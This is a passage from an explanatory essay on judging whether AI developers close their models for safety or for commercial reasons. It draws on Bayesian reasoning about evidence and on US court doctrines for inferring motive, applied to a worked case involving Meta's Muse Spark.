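Counting evidence from the same source more than once can change a verdict substantially. Suppose an observer of the worked case treats the risk rating, an executive's interview about the rating and a press story about the interview as three separate items, each with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.4. The probability of commerce alone then falls to 0.07 instead of 0.28, and the observer becomes 93% confident that safety was sufficient or needed, even though all three items rest on one set of tests that the company ran itself.

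Sceptics can also double-count evidence. A paid API, an executive's remark about pricing and a licence clause that restricts other hosts may all come from one decision to sell access. If so, they are one sign that the company wants revenue, and counting them as three overstates the evidence for a commercial motive.

Most pieces of evidence partly depend on each other, so the observer has to estimate how much each later one adds. The consultants who reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers could have disagreed with Meta, so their agreement adds some evidence beyond the rating. But Meta chose what to put in its report, and a company that had already announced a high rating would be unlikely to publish consultants' doubts about it. If nine in ten sincere companies and seven in ten insincere ones would report such agreement after announcing the rating, the agreement multiplies the odds that Meta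 is sincere by about 1.3.

A practical check is to trace each piece of evidence back to its original source. Items that come from the same test, document or interview should get one joint estimate. Priors need checking too, because they may already include some of the evidence. An observer who already trusts the company because it has said its model is dangerous shouldn't count that statement again when updating.

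### What a second sufficient reason does to the first

According to the discounting principle in psychologist Harold Kelley's *The Processes of Causal Attribution* (1973), people explaining someone's behaviour give less weight to one cause when another plausible cause is also present. For example, a customer about to buy a coat has less reason to believe a shop assistant's compliment because the assistant may want to make the sale, though the coat may well suit him.

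The same principle applies to closed models. Suppose that, of 100 comparable models, half are dangerous enough for their developers to close them for that reason alone, half are valuable enough to close for that reason alone, and the two traits are independent. Then 25 are both, 25 are only dangerous, 25 are only valuable and 25 are neither. Developers close 75 of them, of which 50, or 67%, are dangerous enough. If an observer then learns that a particular closed model was valuable enough, it must be one of 50 models, of which 25 are dangerous enough, so the probability that it was dangerous enough falls from 67% to 50%.

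Closing the model was some evidence that it was dangerous, but the commercial reason explains the closure so well that this evidence disappears. The probability that the model was dangerous therefore returns to what it was before the closure. It does not fall lower, because the commercial reason is no evidence that the model was harmless.

In practice danger and value are related, because both grow with capability. If 35 models are both dangerous and valuable, 15 are only dangerous, 15 are only valuable and 35 are neither, developers close 65 models, and 50 of those, or 77%, were dangerous enough. Among the 50 valuable models, 35, or 70%, were dangerous enough. Finding the commercial reason therefore lowers the probability that a closed model was dangerous enough by only seven points, leaving it well above the 50% the observer began with. A company's business reason for closing a very capable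 model thus weakens the safety explanation less than a critic may think.

If a reliable internal document in the worked case showed that the company would have kept the model closed for revenue alone, the only remaining explanations would be that commerce was enough and safety wasn't, or that either was enough by itself. The probability that safety would have been enough by itself would stay at 60%, because the document rules out one explanation in which safety was enough and one in which it wasn't. But the probability that safety was indispensable would fall from 29% to zero. The company's fear could still be sincere, even though the company would have kept the model closed without that fear.

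### How American courts infer motive

American judges have had to infer people's motives for decades, because many laws forbid an action only if someone took it for a particular reason. Employers and officials seldom admit to a forbidden reason, so courts have developed tests that rely on circumstantial evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977) lists evidence that judges can use to infer a motive. A nonprofit developer wanted to build low-cost, racially integrated housing on land that a Chicago suburb reserved for single-family homes, and the suburb refused to change the zoning. The court said the refusal's heavier effect on minorities wasn't enough to prove a racial motive. Judges should also consider the history of the decision, the sequence of events, departures from the usual procedure, and whether the factors officials normally considered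 important favored a different decision. Minutes and remarks made at the time could matter a great deal. The court said the case would have been very different if the land had always been open to apartments and the suburb had changed the rule when it heard about the project.

The challengers lost on the facts. The area had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959, and the suburb had followed its usual procedure and even held two extra hearings. The one oddity they found was that nobody had asked the suburb's planner for his opinion, but they hadn't shown what role he usually played, so the court couldn't tell whether leaving him out was a departure.

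In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how to test a stated reason. An aircraft maker had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic who had taken part in a protest meant to block traffic to its plant. Green first had to show that he was qualified and that the company had rejected him and kept looking for people with his skills. The company then had to give a legitimate reason, and it named the protest. The court accepted that as sufficient but said Green must have a chance to show that it was a pretext. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had committed comparably serious acts against it would be especially relevant.

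Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned that framework twice in a year, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). The firm adds that the Supreme Court has only assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies when a judge considers ending a case before trial. In a case before the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, a worker who had lost his job at P&G cited Thomas when he asked the judges to abandon it. The dispute is about legal procedure and doesn't cast doubt on the value of comparing similar cases.

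Courts treat evidence from timing strictly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee sued her school district on 1 April 1997. On 10 April her supervisor mentioned that she was thinking of transferring the employee, and the transfer went ahead in May. The district didn't receive the lawsuit until 11 April, the day after the supervisor's remark. The court held that when an employer carries on with a plan it was already considering, this is "no evidence whatever" of a causal link. The employee had also filed a complaint with a government agency 20 months before the transfer, but the court said so long a gap suggested no connection at all. When a case rests on timing alone, the two events must be "very close" in time. Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025) quotes a later ruling that this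 usually means less than three or four months apart.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). A school board declined to renew the contract of Doyle, a teacher who had called a radio station about a new dress code for staff. The Constitution protected that call. He had also made an obscene gesture to students, and the board cited both incidents. The lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board should have had the chance to prove it would have dropped him anyway. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a teacher with a poor record could protect his job by making a controversial phone call shortly before the board decided.

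The court said an employer should be able to act on a bad record even if the protected conduct made it "more certain" of its decision. Under the definition of motive used for AI companies, a reason that only makes a company more willing to do what it would have done anyway still counts as a motive, but such a reason would not have been enough for Doyle to win.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) came closest to the likelihood ratio in *Tellabs v. Makor*. Shareholders accused the chief executive of Tellabs of deliberately misleading them, and the law required their complaint to give facts supporting a "strong inference" of intent. The court called the inquiry "inherently comparative". A judge has to consider all the alleged facts together, along with the innocent explanations, and let the case continue only if a reasonable person would find the guilty explanation at least as convincing as any other.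 The company argued that the case should fail because the executive hadn't sold any shares during the period. The court disagreed, because money is only one possible motive and its absence is only one fact to weigh.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that if someone stole a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody could say there was a strong inference that B was the thief. The majority replied that the police and the owner would find the inference quite strong, and certainly strong enough to investigate further. In effect, they disagreed about what a 50% probability justifies.

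### What carries over to companies and models

The comparative approach of *Tellabs* applies directly here. A company's act supports the safety explanation only to the extent that the act is more probable under a safety motive than under a commercial one, and the observer must consider all the evidence together. The court also held that vague allegations count against the accuser. A critic who calls a company's safety explanation a pretext should likewise have to name an act that a sincere company would have been unlikely to commit.

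The question in *Mt. Healthy* also applies here, but it has to be asked once about each motive. In the worked case, the probability that the company would have kept the model closed without any safety concern is 0.71, the sum of "commerce alone" and "either sufficed". The probability that it would have done so without any commercial reason is 0.60, the sum of "safety alone" and "either sufficed". Both figures are above one half, so a critic and a defender could each prove their point by the standard that civil courts use. In a lawsuit, the law determines which reason is improper and who must prove what. Nobody has forbidden AI companies to close models for profit or for safety, so an observer has no reason to favor one side when both meet the standard.

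The observer can take from *Arlington Heights* both the advice about departures and the warning about the village planner. Meta broke none of its rules by not testing a retrained copy of Muse Spark, because the version of its policy that took effect around the launch requires that test only for an open release. Skipping the test still looks like a departure to someone who expects Meta to consider open release for every model. If Meta also skipped it for Muse Spark Open, whose weights it did publish, that would be a clear departure. Meta's change of policy the day before the launch resembles the court's example of a suddenly altered zoning rule. But the change is mainly evidence about the product launch, because both versions of the policy were obstacles to publishing the weights.

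The comparison in *McDonnell Douglas* is harder to make for AI developers. A large employer may have dozens of workers who broke the same rule, while an AI developer has a handful of models that differ in size, capability and age. Sometimes there is one good match, such as a closed model and an open one with the same risk rating. The observer should then ask how the company treated each model, rather than whether its stated reason sounds plausible.

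The reasoning in *Breeden* about plans already under way can be used against both explanations. Zuckerberg warned in July 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced, probably before it had any test results from Muse Spark. If Meta had already planned by then to keep its next flagship closed, the high risk rating can't have caused that decision, just as the lawsuit in that case can't have caused a transfer that the supervisor was already considering. However, a general warning isn't a plan, and he gave safety as one of his reasons. The limit of three or four months doesn't carry over, because it takes no account of how often events happen. By the chance-match formula, a 90-day gap is almost no evidence at a company that has five financial events a year.

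The largest difference is that courts can force people to answer. Green's lawyers could ask for the company's hiring records, and Doyle's had a letter in which the superintendent gave his reasons. Even courts have limits. In *Arlington Heights*, the challengers questioned only one member of the village board at trial and could not ask why members had voted as they did. An outsider studying an AI company usually has only what the company chose to publish. The outsider should expect to end with a wider range of probabilities than a jury would, and shouldn't treat a company's failure to answer a blog post like a failure to answer a judge.

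### Common errors and their symptoms

Most bad judgements about closed models come from a few habits, which an observer can usually recognise in a draft before publishing it.

| Error | Symptom | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming one motive | The argument stops as soon as it has found a commercial reason, or a safety reason | Estimate what the company would have done without that reason |
| Choosing events after the fact | The list of events or the length of the window changes from one company to the next | Fix both before looking up the dates |
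| Charity only towards favoured companies | The same act is prudence at one company and a pretext at another | Swap the names and see whether the estimate changes |
| Treating secrecy as guilt | Silence counts against the company, with no estimate of how many sincere ones would also be silent | Compare it with what similar companies disclose |
| Counting evidence twice | Several articles lead back to one announcement | Group items by their original source |

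Looking for one real reason is the most common of these and the hardest to give up, because a single reason makes a better story. The court in *Arlington Heights* observed that officials with broad responsibilities rarely act on a single concern, or even a clearly dominant one. A company's decisions are no simpler, since it has to satisfy customers, investors, regulators and its own researchers. In the worked case, an observer who considered only safety alone or commerce alone would have put safety at 38% and commerce at 62%, and missed the explanation that was more probable than either.

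Observers find it hard to notice when they are being charitable to a company they favour, because its explanation sounds reasonable to them. They therefore need to hold every AI company to the same standard of proof. American courts now have a similar rule for discrimination claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains that in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously barred judges from demanding more evidence of discrimination from members of a majority group than from members of a minority.

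An observer can apply the same standard to two companies and still assign them different numbers. The absence of a test of an open release counts more against Meta than it would against Anthropic, but only because their release histories differ, which anyone can check. If the only difference the observer can name is that one company seems more trustworthy, that impression belongs in the prior, where readers can see and dispute it. Including it in the likelihood of every act as well would count it again each time.

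Disclosure can help competitors, so even sincere companies have a reason to keep secrets. People who treat secrecy as a sign of guilt usually forget this. It is just as easy to mistake candor for sincerity. A company that closed a model for money can still publish a long and candid report on the model's dangers, as long as the dangers are real and describing them doesn't hurt its business.

### A verdict in four sentences

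A verdict is most useful if readers can check it later. It should state a probability for what the company would have done in different circumstances, name the evidence that mattered most, admit how far the answer depends on the starting view, and say what would change it. It should also round the numbers, since 0.29 came from a dozen guesses and "about 30%" conveys the same information more honestly. For the imaginary company, a verdict could read:

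The company would probably have kept this model closed for business reasons even if its tests had found it harmless (about 70%), and its fear of misuse would probably also have been enough by itself (about 60%). The best evidence that the danger mattered is that the model crossed a risk threshold. The lack of a test of an open release suggests that the company wasn't seriously considering one. The chance that it would have published a harmless version is therefore about 30%, though people with different but reasonable starting views could put it anywhere from 10% to 55%. That estimate should rise sharply if the company gives away a harmless model that customers would have paid for, and fall to almost zero if it keeps such a model closed.
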